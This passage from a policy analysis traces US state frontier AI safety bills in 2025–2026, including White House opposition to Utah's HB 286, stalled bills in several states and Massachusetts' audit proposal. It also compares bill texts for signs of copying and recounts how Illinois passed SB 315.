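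HB 286 used SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. Large developers that ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The revised text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), also required developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could have sued for remedies including reinstatement and damages.

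A Utah House committee recommended the revised bill on January 27 by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 5, members "circled" the bill on the House floor, which in Utah means putting it on hold until the chamber decides to return to it. Both dates come from the action history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

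A week later, on February 12, the White House put its opposition in writing in a one-sentence memo from its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo contains no legal argument and identifies no provision that the White House wanted changed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the state Senate majority leader, although the bill was still in the House.

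White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times in the preceding weeks and urged him to drop the bill, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. The bill's Senate sponsor, Republican Michael McKell, confirmed that the White House had objected. He told KUER (2026), a public radio station, that the objections concerned national security, but did not explain how a requirement to publish safety plans would threaten it.

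The memo and McKell's statement show that the White House intervened, but it is less clear whether this killed the bill. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that Casey Snider, the House majority leader, moved to circle the bill days after the memo. According to the action history, however, the House circled it on February 5, a week before the memo. Snider may have made a second motion, but the memo cannot have caused the February 5 hold. The private conversations might have, since some could have taken place by then. The hold could also have been routine, because the official estimate of the bill's cost had become public only the day before.

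The White House probably helped keep the bill from coming back. Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz responded to the memo by saying that he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill. Legislators were still willing to regulate AI in other ways that session. News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill* reported that bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced. More than 50 Republican state legislators from around the country wrote to Trump to object to the pressure on Utah, and a parents' group, ParentsRISE!, asked the state's leaders to revive the bill, but it never received a final vote.

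On March 6 the House moved HB 286 to its file of bills not passed (BillTrack50, 2026). The bill never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast wrote in November that it had died there. It still needed a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature, so its easy passage through one committee does not show that it would otherwise have become law.

### Virginia

Virginia is the only other state where a leading legislator has blamed federal pressure for the lack of AI regulation in 2026. Cliff Hayes, a Democrat who chairs the legislature's joint technology committee, said at the time that the executive order had stopped legislators from regulating AI that year, according to Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026). He was speaking about AI regulation in general, not about HB 713 and SB 365. His account is still somewhat credible, because a Democratic committee chair had nothing obvious to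 gain politically by admitting that a federal threat had worked.

In October 2026, Hayes promised that Virginia would regulate AI in its 2027 session. He did not say what had changed, though the federal government had approved all the projects in its broadband programme by August. He expected to take up chatbots, children's online safety and privacy, so it is unclear whether anyone will bring back the frontier bill.

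Virginia is also short of specialist staff, which can make another state's text or a group's draft attractive. Drew Dickinson, who works for the legislature's research commission, told the committee that the state's bill-drafting office has "limited technology law expertise" and that hiring outside lawyers might be cheaper than building that expertise, Radio IQ also reported.

### Michigan, Nebraska and Tennessee

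Michigan's HB 4668, like HB 286, has a Republican sponsor. Gluck and colleagues found that Democrats introduced more than 75% of state AI bills in 2025. Bills often fail because their sponsor is in the minority party, but that does not explain why HB 4668 has not passed, because Republicans have controlled the Michigan House since January 2025. Democrats control the Senate, so the bill needs support from both parties. Michigan's legislature works in two-year terms, and HB 4668 will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it first.

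Nebraska's LB 1083 and Tennessee's HB 1898 broadly resemble Utah's bill. The IAPP classifies all three as covering both frontier models and generative AI, and counts five kinds of developer duty in each. Nebraska has a single legislative chamber, so LB 1083 had to pass fewer votes than any other bill in the table. The Nebraska and Tennessee bills were still active on March 3, 2026, three weeks after the White House memo on Utah, but neither became law before the legislative sessions ended that spring.

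The failure of these three bills does not show that the White House or the AI companies stopped them as well. More than nine in ten of the AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked failed in 2025, before the executive order existed, and a bill can fail simply because no one who controls the calendar schedules a vote. Legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee almost certainly knew what had happened in Utah, and a state leader who had seen that memo might have wanted to avoid receiving one. But attributing these failures to outside pressure would take evidence like that from Utah, where there is a signed-off memo, a named legislator who confirmed the contact and a dated record of each step.

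### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts proposal has come closest to enactment outside Illinois, as part of a much larger bill. In spring 2026, Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, filed an economic development bill to finance research, housing and business growth. Her draft had no AI safeguards. A joint committee approved a version of the bill by 18 votes to 0 on June 22, according to the Massachusetts Senate (2026), and the House passed the bill on July 8.

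The Massachusetts Senate's budget committee added frontier AI rules to an economic development bill on July 16, 2026. That version required large frontier developers to write safety frameworks and let the attorney general sue those that violated the new safety requirement. The Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* describes a commission that would consider, among other things, whether to require audits. Eight days later, the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported that senators had passed the package just after midnight with AI regulations attached. By then, the text itself required audits.

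Under the Senate's final version, an outside auditor would review each year whether a large developer was following its own safety framework and meeting its transparency duties, much as in Illinois. Separately, outside evaluators would assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, without being limited to the risks and tests in the developer's framework. This goes beyond the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which measure a developer's precautions against its own framework. The evaluators' findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

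Accounts differ on how often these evaluations would take place. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that they would happen at least once every 120 days. According to Steptoe's summary, developers would update their risk reports every 180 days, with an outside evaluation within 30 days of each update. Either way, a model would face an outside evaluation at least about twice a year.

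Two AI companies spoke publicly about the proposal. Anthropic supported it, calling it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI opposed it and wanted Massachusetts to match Illinois, arguing that frequent evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators feared. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

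The AI rules have a better chance of passing in a borrowing bill that the governor and both chambers want than in a separate bill like S 2630, but they are also easy to trade away. Ryan notes that House members and Healey still had to agree to them. Steptoe's tracker lists the economic development bill as having passed both chambers, but that does not mean the House had approved the AI rules.

A committee of six negotiators from both chambers has had the bill since the end of July. New legislative rules made July 31 the deadline for sending bills to such committees, which have until January 5 to produce a compromise and get it through both chambers. In mid-November, a statehouse reporter told NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) that there was little sign of how any of these talks were going and no real urgency. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the week of Thanksgiving, according to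 the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026). The bill has stalled because the chambers have not reached an agreement, but neither chamber has voted it down.

### Auditing measures that passed

Several states have meanwhile acted on outside auditing without putting any duty on frontier developers. Their measures concern independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies that a state would license to judge whether an AI system meets set standards for safety and risk. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe four state measures besides the Illinois audit requirement that have passed:

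- Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, lets the state's technology commission study whether such organisations would be feasible and useful.
- Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, starts a pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against standards that it sets.
- California's SB 813, passed in September, lets organisations earn an official designation from a state agency by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use them.
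- California's AB 1405, a companion bill, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

An Ohio bill from December 2025, HB 628, would create a voluntary licence along the same lines.

These measures probably passed more easily because they require almost nothing of the companies that build frontier models. According to Gluck and colleagues, an earlier version of SB 813 would even have let a developer cite a certified audit as a defence in a lawsuit. The measures may still matter for later frontier laws, because licences and pilots could help create the auditing industry that the audits once proposed for SB 53 would have needed. Evaluators also need paying customers, though, and a mandate like the one in Illinois, or the stricter one before the Massachusetts negotiators, would provide them.

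A count of enacted measures can overstate how far frontier duties have spread. Steptoe's August tracker, which follows five states, lists four enacted measures that restrict AI developers and users, but only Illinois SB 315 brought frontier duties to a new state. The other three are Virginia's study, RAISE, and the chapter amendment that rewrote RAISE.

### Prospects for the 2027 sessions

Most of the stalled bills would have to be reintroduced in 2027, in legislatures changed by the November 2026 elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats gained full control of six more states and now hold 30 governorships. They expect that states may move faster than Congress on technology. So far, however, party control has been a poor predictor of whether a state passes AI legislation. By July 2026, 69% of the states under full Democratic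 control and 61% of those under full Republican control had enacted an AI law of some kind.

In Utah, Fiefia defied the White House and still won the June Republican primary for state senate, taking 69.5% of the vote against the incumbent, Dan McCay. He takes his seat in January. As of late November, it was unclear whether he would introduce another frontier bill.

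## Comparing the texts of the bills

The frontier bills that followed California's and New York's fall into three groups. Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668 date from the first half of 2025 and resemble SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. Illinois SB 315, Massachusetts S 2630 and New York's amended RAISE Act follow SB 53. Illinois HB 4705, Nebraska LB 1083, Utah HB 286 and probably Tennessee HB 1898 combine much of SB 53 with child-protection plans for chatbots. The groups overlap. SB 315, for example, has definitions from California, a registration scheme like New York's, and audit rules whose wording goes back to SB 1047.

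Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as using the "same core regulatory template", and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says SB 315 is "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". Identical sentences and shared mistakes are stronger evidence of such borrowing than similar duties, which would be weak evidence on their own.

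### Ten features compared

The table compares six texts on ten features. Its Illinois columns come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) (HB 3506), *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (HB 4705), and *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted). The last two rows show how many features of each text agree with SB 53 and with RAISE as passed in June 2025. Trivial differences, such as "more than 100" deaths instead of "100 or more", count as agreement.

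| Feature | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | HB 3506 | HB 4705 | RAISE, amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | None | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Company size test | $500 million revenue | $100 million spent on computing | $100 million spent on computing | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
| Deaths or serious injuries | Over 50 | 100 or more | Over 100 | Over 50 | Over 50 | Over 50 |
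| Name of the safety document | Frontier AI framework | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Public safety and child protection plan | Frontier AI framework | Frontier AI framework |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | None | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly third-party audit | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
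| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Agreement with SB 53 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
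| Agreement with RAISE, June 2025 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

SB 315, for example, matches SB 53 on every feature compared except the deadline, the audit and the penalty, for a score of 7. It matches the June version of RAISE only on the computing threshold, the deadline and the attorney general's role, for a score of 3.

HB 4705 has the same two scores as SB 315, yet the two Illinois bills match each other on only six features. For instance, only one bans releases that pose an unreasonable risk. The scores also weight all features equally, though a developer would care much more about a release ban than about the name of a document. HB 3506 ties at 4 to 4, so the count alone isn't enough to tell which law it resembles more.

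SB 315 is closer to New York's amended act than to SB 53, agreeing with the New York act on eight features and with SB 53 on seven. It differs from the New York act only on audits and whistleblower protection. WAND's *AI regulation*, a local television report on the Illinois House vote, quotes a description of the bill's provisions as closely mirroring New York law.

CSIS describes two more bills in enough detail for a partial score. The original Massachusetts S 2630 matches SB 53 on all six features that CSIS reports: the computing threshold, the revenue test, the number of casualties, the 15-day deadline, the lack of mandatory audits, and whistleblower protection. The Massachusetts Senate later put a stricter version in its economic development package. Michigan's HB 4668 is close to HB 3506. Both rely on spending instead of a computing threshold, set the casualty figure at about 100, require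 audits, protect whistleblowers, and let developers decide when to report incidents.

The spending tests in Michigan's bill and HB 3506 differ. Michigan's bill would cover models that cost over $5 million if the developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks this was meant to cover cheap but capable models like DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CSIS also says that HB 3506 has the same yearly test, but the bill's text does not include one. It defines a developer as someone who has trained at least one model at a computing cost of $100 million or more, so it would not cover a company that had built only cheaper models.

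### What HB 3506 inherited from SB 1047

Representative Daniel Didech introduced HB 3506 on February 18, 2025. The New York Senate's version of RAISE appeared five weeks later, and Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53 on July 8. HB 3506's duties therefore could not have come from either of these texts, even if the wording looks similar.

A drafting error suggests that SB 1047 could be a source for HB 3506. HB 3506 regulates "foundation models" that pose "critical risk", but its definition of an employee refers to people who address critical harm from "covered models and covered model derivatives", which the bill doesn't define. SB 1047 defined both terms and used them in its own definition of an employee, which CSIS notes extended to contractors and subcontractors working on derivative models. The 1931 fair trade laws contained the same kind of copied mistake.

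HB 3506 also lists factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a developer breached its ordinary duty to take reasonable care, including the quality of its safety protocol and how its risk management compared with other developers'. SB 1047 had a similar list. Only the attorney general could seek penalties under HB 3506, but the list could have mattered in lawsuits by victims.

In other respects the bill was much lighter than SB 1047, with no shutdown requirement and no release ban. A developer would have had to write, publish and follow a protocol covering 13 topics, and publish a risk report at least every 90 days. For each type of critical risk, the report would have had to identify the capabilities of whichever of the developer's models, released or not, would be most dangerous without safeguards. An auditor would have checked yearly whether the developer followed the protocol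 and whether the protocol was clear enough to assess compliance.

HB 3506, an Illinois bill from February 2025, already used published commitments in place of SB 1047's precautions, a change that SB 53 later made law. It also contained some of SB 53's wording. It defines critical risk by four routes to mass harm: weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with limited human intervention, and a model "evading the control of its developer or user". The enacted SB 53 has almost the same phrase about evading control. CSIS credits SB 53 as the first of the American bills to add loss of control, but it did not include HB 3506 in its comparison.

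California's drafters might have taken the phrase from Illinois, or drafters in both states might have used an unpublished source. Either way, the wording did not spread from a finished California law.

Michigan's HB 4668 dates from June 2025, also before SB 53 had transparency duties. Its sponsor could have drawn on SB 1047, HB 3506 or RAISE. HB 4668 includes audits and whistleblower protection, both of which RAISE had lost by the time it passed, so HB 3506, or whatever draft it was based on, is a more likely source than RAISE.

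### Copies of SB 53 in Illinois

In February 2026, Illinois legislators introduced bills openly based on California's SB 53. HB 4799 (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Safety Measures Act*, 2026) would have created the "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act", which is also SB 53's official title. It included a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute, as did SB 3312 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). A computing cluster is not an obvious part of a safety law, and California's law included one only because Wiener had combined the two subjects.

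SB 315 dropped ILCompute but kept much of SB 53's language. Its framework covers ten topics in nearly the same words, and its definition of catastrophic risk has the same three routes to harm and the same three exceptions. It lists theft, "including theft by false pretense", among the crimes a model might commit. Theft by false pretense is a California legal term; the Illinois criminal code refers to obtaining property by deception. HB 4705 also uses the California phrase, but HB 3506 had referred to Illinois's own criminal code.

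The provisions that SB 315 shares with New York's amended law are administrative. They require large frontier developers to file ownership statements and share the state's costs. In Illinois, a privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, and a publicly traded one must list everyone with at least 50%. The section on these statements uses two terms that the act never defines. It refers to "the owner" where it should say the developer, and it penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing. Both terms look like leftovers from another text, and New York's was the only earlier frontier law to require such statements.

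Illinois kept the audits that California and New York had dropped. Some of the language in SB 315's audit rules comes from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed almost two years before Illinois's governor signed SB 315. Under HB 3506 and HB 4705, both sponsored by Didech, the auditor mainly looks for breaches of the developer's own safety document and for passages too vague to check. Under SB 315, the auditor instead determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The lead auditor must sign to certify the results. SB 1047's audit section had the same phrase about senior personnel and the same signature requirement.

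Illinois's SB 315 specifies what auditors must report, but its penalties for audit failures apply only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them. CSIS writes that auditors could face penalties under the Illinois and Michigan texts, which is wrong for Illinois.

SB 315 has a broken cross-reference as well. It exempts from public records requests any employee report "made under Section 30", but Section 30 covers the act's relationship to other laws, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Read literally, the exemption applies to nothing. In HB 4705 the whistleblower rules are in Section 30, so someone may have moved text from that bill, or from an unpublished draft with the same numbering, without correcting the reference. HB 4705 has no such public records exemption, so at least one more text must have been involved.

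The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) shows that these errors were already in the text Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, 2026. Legislators made small changes after that, such as removing two sentences on who counts as the developer when an unaffiliated company modifies a frontier model.

### Incident deadlines and whistleblowers in the enacted laws

Published comparisons disagree about the usual deadline for reporting incidents under the Illinois law, SB 315. CSIS gives it as 15 days, the same as California's, while Davis Wright Tremaine, WAND and the Illinois Senate Republicans give 72 hours. The statute sets it at 72 hours from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. CSIS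 may have confused SB 315 with HB 4705, another Illinois bill, which sets a 15-day deadline.

With a 15-day deadline, SB 315 would match California's SB 53 on eight features and New York's amended act on seven, so California's law would look like the more likely model.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine correctly notes that Illinois and California protect whistleblowers and New York's frontier law does not. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, although the firm presents Illinois's channel as going beyond California's approach. Illinois does add access to the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

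SB 315's whistleblower protection is also narrower than in Illinois's earlier bills. Like SB 53, SB 315 defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. HB 3506 covered all of a developer's employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Under SB 315, an engineer outside the safety team who noticed a danger would have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which the bill leaves in place.

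### The bills with child-protection plans

HB 4705 and its Senate companion, SB 3261, apply to two kinds of company. Large frontier developers must plan for catastrophic risk, while "large chatbot providers" must plan for the risk that a chatbot will cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The thresholds for a large chatbot provider are $25 million in annual revenue and a million monthly users of a service that minors are likely to use. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a frontier developer and $50,000 for a chatbot provider.

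The half of HB 4705 that covers frontier AI comes largely from California's SB 53. Its findings repeat SB 53's almost word for word, including some that make little sense in the new bill. They list whistleblower protections and public information sharing as the key instruments of transparency but omit independent audits, which HB 4705 requires every year. That omission made sense in SB 53 because California had dropped its audit requirement.

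HB 4705 resembles the enacted version of SB 53 in some places and earlier versions in others. Incident reports go to the attorney general, and theft of model weights counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Both rules were in California's July 2025 text but not in the final law, and the audit requirement was in the California bill for part of that summer. The thresholds of $500 million and 50 casualties match the final law. The drafter may have combined two versions or used one from between July and September. HB 4705 also has a release ban, like RAISE as passed in June 2025, and requires a developer's plan to be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if the plan works as intended.

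HB 4705 shares several terms and provisions with other bills introduced at about the same time. The original text of Utah's HB 286 calls for "public safety and child protection plans" and prohibits misleading statements about "covered risks". HB 4705 uses both terms, which do not appear in SB 53 or RAISE. Nebraska's bill applies to large frontier developers and large chatbot providers. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement*, it also has the attorney general review definitions every year and sets different penalties for different kinds of company, as HB 4705 does.

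The Nebraska Legislature's *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* defines an AI model in exactly the same words as HB 4705, and an affiliate in the same words apart from a comma. These matches are less informative than the chatbot terms, because SB 53 has nearly the same definitions and the drafters of both bills could have copied them from there.

The timing makes it unlikely that each state simply copied the last. FastDemocracy's *LB 1083* (2026) dates the Nebraska bill to January 15, 2026, and BillTrack50 dates the introduction of Fiefia's Utah bill to January 20, although its text is dated January 19. Four days would be a short time to find and adapt Nebraska's bill, though it's possible. Didech had probably filed Illinois's HB 4705 by February 6, when the Illinois House referred the higher-numbered HB 4799 to its Rules Committee.

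A small difference in wording is also evidence against the text having passed from Nebraska to Illinois. The findings in both states' bills end by saying that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Illinois's HB 4705, like California's SB 53, specifies care "in their development and deployment of frontier models". Nebraska's bill omits these words, so the full sentence in HB 4705 could not have come from Nebraska's bill alone.

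The simplest explanation is that legislators in several states received the same draft, based on SB 53, before it was published. The sponsors included Didech, a Democrat, and Fiefia, a Republican, so they may not have belonged to the same political network. The texts do not show who wrote the draft.

Tennessee's HB 1898 probably belongs in this group too, but the evidence is much weaker. The IAPP tracker gives it the same scope code as the Illinois, Nebraska and Utah bills, but it also gives that code to Connecticut's SB 5, a broader bill.

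### A family tree

The tree puts each bill under its most likely main source and uses the date when each text's frontier duties first became public, where this is known, because the date on a bill can be misleading. SB 315 dates from January 24, 2025, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but it was then a shell bill, a placeholder that legislators can fill later. Edly-Allen filed the first amendment with frontier rules on May 11, 2026. Using the earlier date would make SB 315 older than HB 3506 and every version of SB 53 with transparency duties.

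```
SB 1047, California (February 2024)
|
+-- HB 3506, Illinois (February 2025)
|     +-- HB 4668, Michigan (June 2025; or from a shared draft)
|
+-- RAISE as passed, New York (bill March 2025, passed June 2025)
|
+-- SB 53, California (duties added July 2025, signed September 2025)
      |
      +-- S 2630, Massachusetts
      +-- HB 4799 and SB 3312, Illinois (February 2026)
      +-- RAISE as amended, New York (January 2026)
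      |     +-- SB 315, Illinois (text added May 2026)
      |
      +-- Probable shared draft with child-protection plans
            +-- LB 1083, Nebraska (January 15, 2026)
            +-- HB 286, Utah (January 20, 2026)
            +-- HB 4705 / SB 3261, Illinois (by early February 2026)
            +-- HB 1898, Tennessee (uncertain)
```

Many of these bills drew on several earlier ones, so a tree diagram that gives each bill one parent leaves out some of the connections. New York's amended act kept the 72-hour deadline from its June version. SB 315 could equally be placed under SB 3312, which had the same title and lead sponsor, and SB 315's audit rules would need a separate line back to SB 1047. The audits in HB 4705 resemble those in HB 3506. SB 53's position is also uncertain, because some of its wording first appeared in HB 3506.

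SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), does not belong on the tree. It would have protected developers from liability, and a developer could have met its requirements by agreeing to be bound by European Union safety rules. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, yet it uses the old term "safety and security protocol". Legislators have used that term both to impose duties and to limit liability, so it is weak evidence of a bill's origin or purpose.

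### Common ancestors

The bills may also be similar because their drafters drew on the same earlier ideas. One possible source is Executive Order 14110, which supplied the 10^26 computing threshold and which CSIS considers the first internationally influential document on frontier AI governance. The order explains the shared number well, since drafters could have chosen a different one, as the European Union did when it set a threshold ten times lower for its strictest rules. But the order cannot explain everything the bills have in common, because HB 3506 and the Michigan bill do not use the computing threshold.

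Companies' own safety policies may also explain some of the similarities between the bills. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before any of the bills existed. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. Laws that make developers publish a safety framework would naturally cover the topics in existing frameworks, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights.

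On July 7, 2025, Anthropic proposed a law, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, for use at the state, federal or international level. It would have applied only to the largest developers, with suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital. A covered company would publish a "secure development framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarise its testing when it released a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who reported it. CSIS was surprised to find no requirement to protect model weights from theft, and noted that industry proposals were the least demanding it studied.

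Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53 the day after Anthropic published its proposal, and both used a revenue test of $100 million. The match suggests a connection, but a drafter could hardly have built the bill on the proposal in one day. Any connection would have come through earlier conversations or a shared source, but the match may also be a coincidence, since $100 million is a convenient round number. SB 53 also required incident reporting and security measures that Anthropic's proposal lacked. The proposal came too late to have inspired HB 3506, RAISE or the Michigan bill.

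Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta of CSIS make the broadest case for a common origin. They compared nine frameworks: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, the Michigan bill, Massachusetts S 2630, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. All nine called for a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. They differed much more in scope. The European code, for example, covers smaller models and addresses harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

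Caroli and Mehta conclude that the frameworks evolved together, among the same people, between late 2023 and 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead the code's work on transparency and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned. State legislators coordinated their bills. Many of the same civil society groups took part in both Europe and the United States, and the same few companies commented on every proposal.

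This argument seriously weakens the claim that SB 53 supplied the basic idea. A legislator who wanted developers to publish safety frameworks in 2025 could have got the idea from a company, a European draft or SB 1047. The four shared measures are also so general that their presence in a bill is almost no evidence of whom its drafter copied. Some states would probably have introduced bills like HB 3506 even if SB 53 had never existed.

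Common ancestry explains the later texts much less well. SB 315 has the combination of 50 casualties and $500 million in revenue, the ten framework topics in SB 53's order, and SB 53's rule that a model deceiving its developer counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit the deception. None of these appear in the executive order, the Seoul commitments or Anthropic's proposal. CSIS itself suggests that SB 53's final version had a "lock-in effect", after which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. The template claim is therefore strong for the wording of bills from late 2025 onward, but weak for the general approach or for bills introduced before July 2025.

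The two explanations can both be true, because people who advised on bills in several states could have passed on exact wording as well as ideas.

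## How Illinois passed SB 315

SB 315 is the only frontier transparency law outside California and New York, so its history best shows what advocates, legislators and companies each did to get one passed. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed its frontier provisions on May 11, 2026, and the House gave final approval 16 days later. Most of the bargaining had happened by then. Legislators had spent three months on competing bills, and companies had negotiated over the new text in private.

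### Three Senate bills in February 2026

Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed two frontier AI bills on February 3, 2026. The stricter one, SB 3261, was the Senate version of Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705. Like that bill, it called for child-protection plans for chatbots and, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), third-party audits. The milder one, SB 3312, followed California's SB 53, and its summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) does not mention audits.

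A day later, Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced SB 3444. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) calls the bill an initiative of OpenAI. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) also reports the company's support, citing Wired.

The bill would have limited developers' liability for the worst AI disasters, those with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. People injured by a company can often win damages by proving that it was careless, but victims of these disasters would have had to prove intent or recklessness if the developer had published the required documents and followed its safety protocol before releasing the model.

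Developers could also have qualified by giving a federal agency access to their models for evaluation. The bill, SB 3444, also treated compliance with a similar law in another state as compliance with its own requirements. A company that already followed SB 53 could arguably have gained protection from Illinois lawsuits without doing anything new.

Fortune (2026) reported on April 17 that Anthropic took the other side by supporting SB 3261, and that experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Fortune also wrote that SB 3261 would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death or severe emotional distress. But the text of HB 4705, which has the same official summary as SB 3261, would have required chatbot providers to plan for such harm and report it, without making them liable for the harm itself.

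### The April hearings and the private talks

A Senate subcommittee on AI and social media heard nearly four dozen bills on April 9 and 10, including one presented by Edly-Allen. The subcommittee's chair, Cunningham, was the sponsor of OpenAI's bill.

Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology industry group, warned that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" that companies might leave. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, argued for regulation. According to Cutinello, Wisor told senators that at least three leading AI companies had disclosed that their models might help novices build biological weapons.

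Anthropic and OpenAI hired lobbyists in Springfield and joined closed-door talks, as Moore reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (2026). Edly-Allen then dropped SB 3261 in favour of SB 315, a new text that came out of these talks. She told Moore that "recommendations and red lines" led to the change, but the article does not identify whose they were. Anthropic had supported SB 3261, so it is unlikely to have objected to that bill's child-protection plan. OpenAI may have objected, or Senate leaders may have preferred to deal with chatbots separately.

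OpenAI's position changed most. In April it backed a bill that would have limited its liability, but by May 13 it supported one with yearly audits and no such limit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, probably meaning OpenAI. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said that state laws like this one were helping to create a nationwide approach in practice while Congress failed to act.

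The House had been working separately. Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch had formed a group of House Democrats, led by Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, to agree on an approach to AI. In mid-May she said her colleagues were still examining the Senate's proposals, and Moore was unsure whether the two chambers would agree.

### Passage in 16 days

The dates and votes below come mainly from LegiScan.

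| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 24, 2025 | Senator Don Harmon files SB 315 as a shell bill |
| March 19, 2025 | Senate Executive Committee approves the shell, 11 to 0 |
| May 7, 2026 | Senate revives the bill |
| May 11 | Edly-Allen files Amendment 1, the first text on frontier AI |
| May 13 | Senate Democrats announce the bill; the committee approves the amendment, 13 to 0 |
| May 19 | Edly-Allen files Amendment 2, a full rewrite |
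| May 20 | The committee approves the rewrite, 13 to 0 |
| May 21 | Senate passes the bill, 52 to 5 |
| May 26 | House Executive Committee approves it, 12 to 0 |
| May 27 | House passes it, 110 to 0 |
| July 6 | Governor JB Pritzker signs it |

Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation* describes the shell bill as a technical change to a law on predatory loans. The shell had already been through a Senate committee and two of the three readings that Illinois bills need in each chamber, so Edly-Allen could wait to publish a text until the negotiators had one. As a result, critics outside the talks had only two days between the first public text and the first committee vote.

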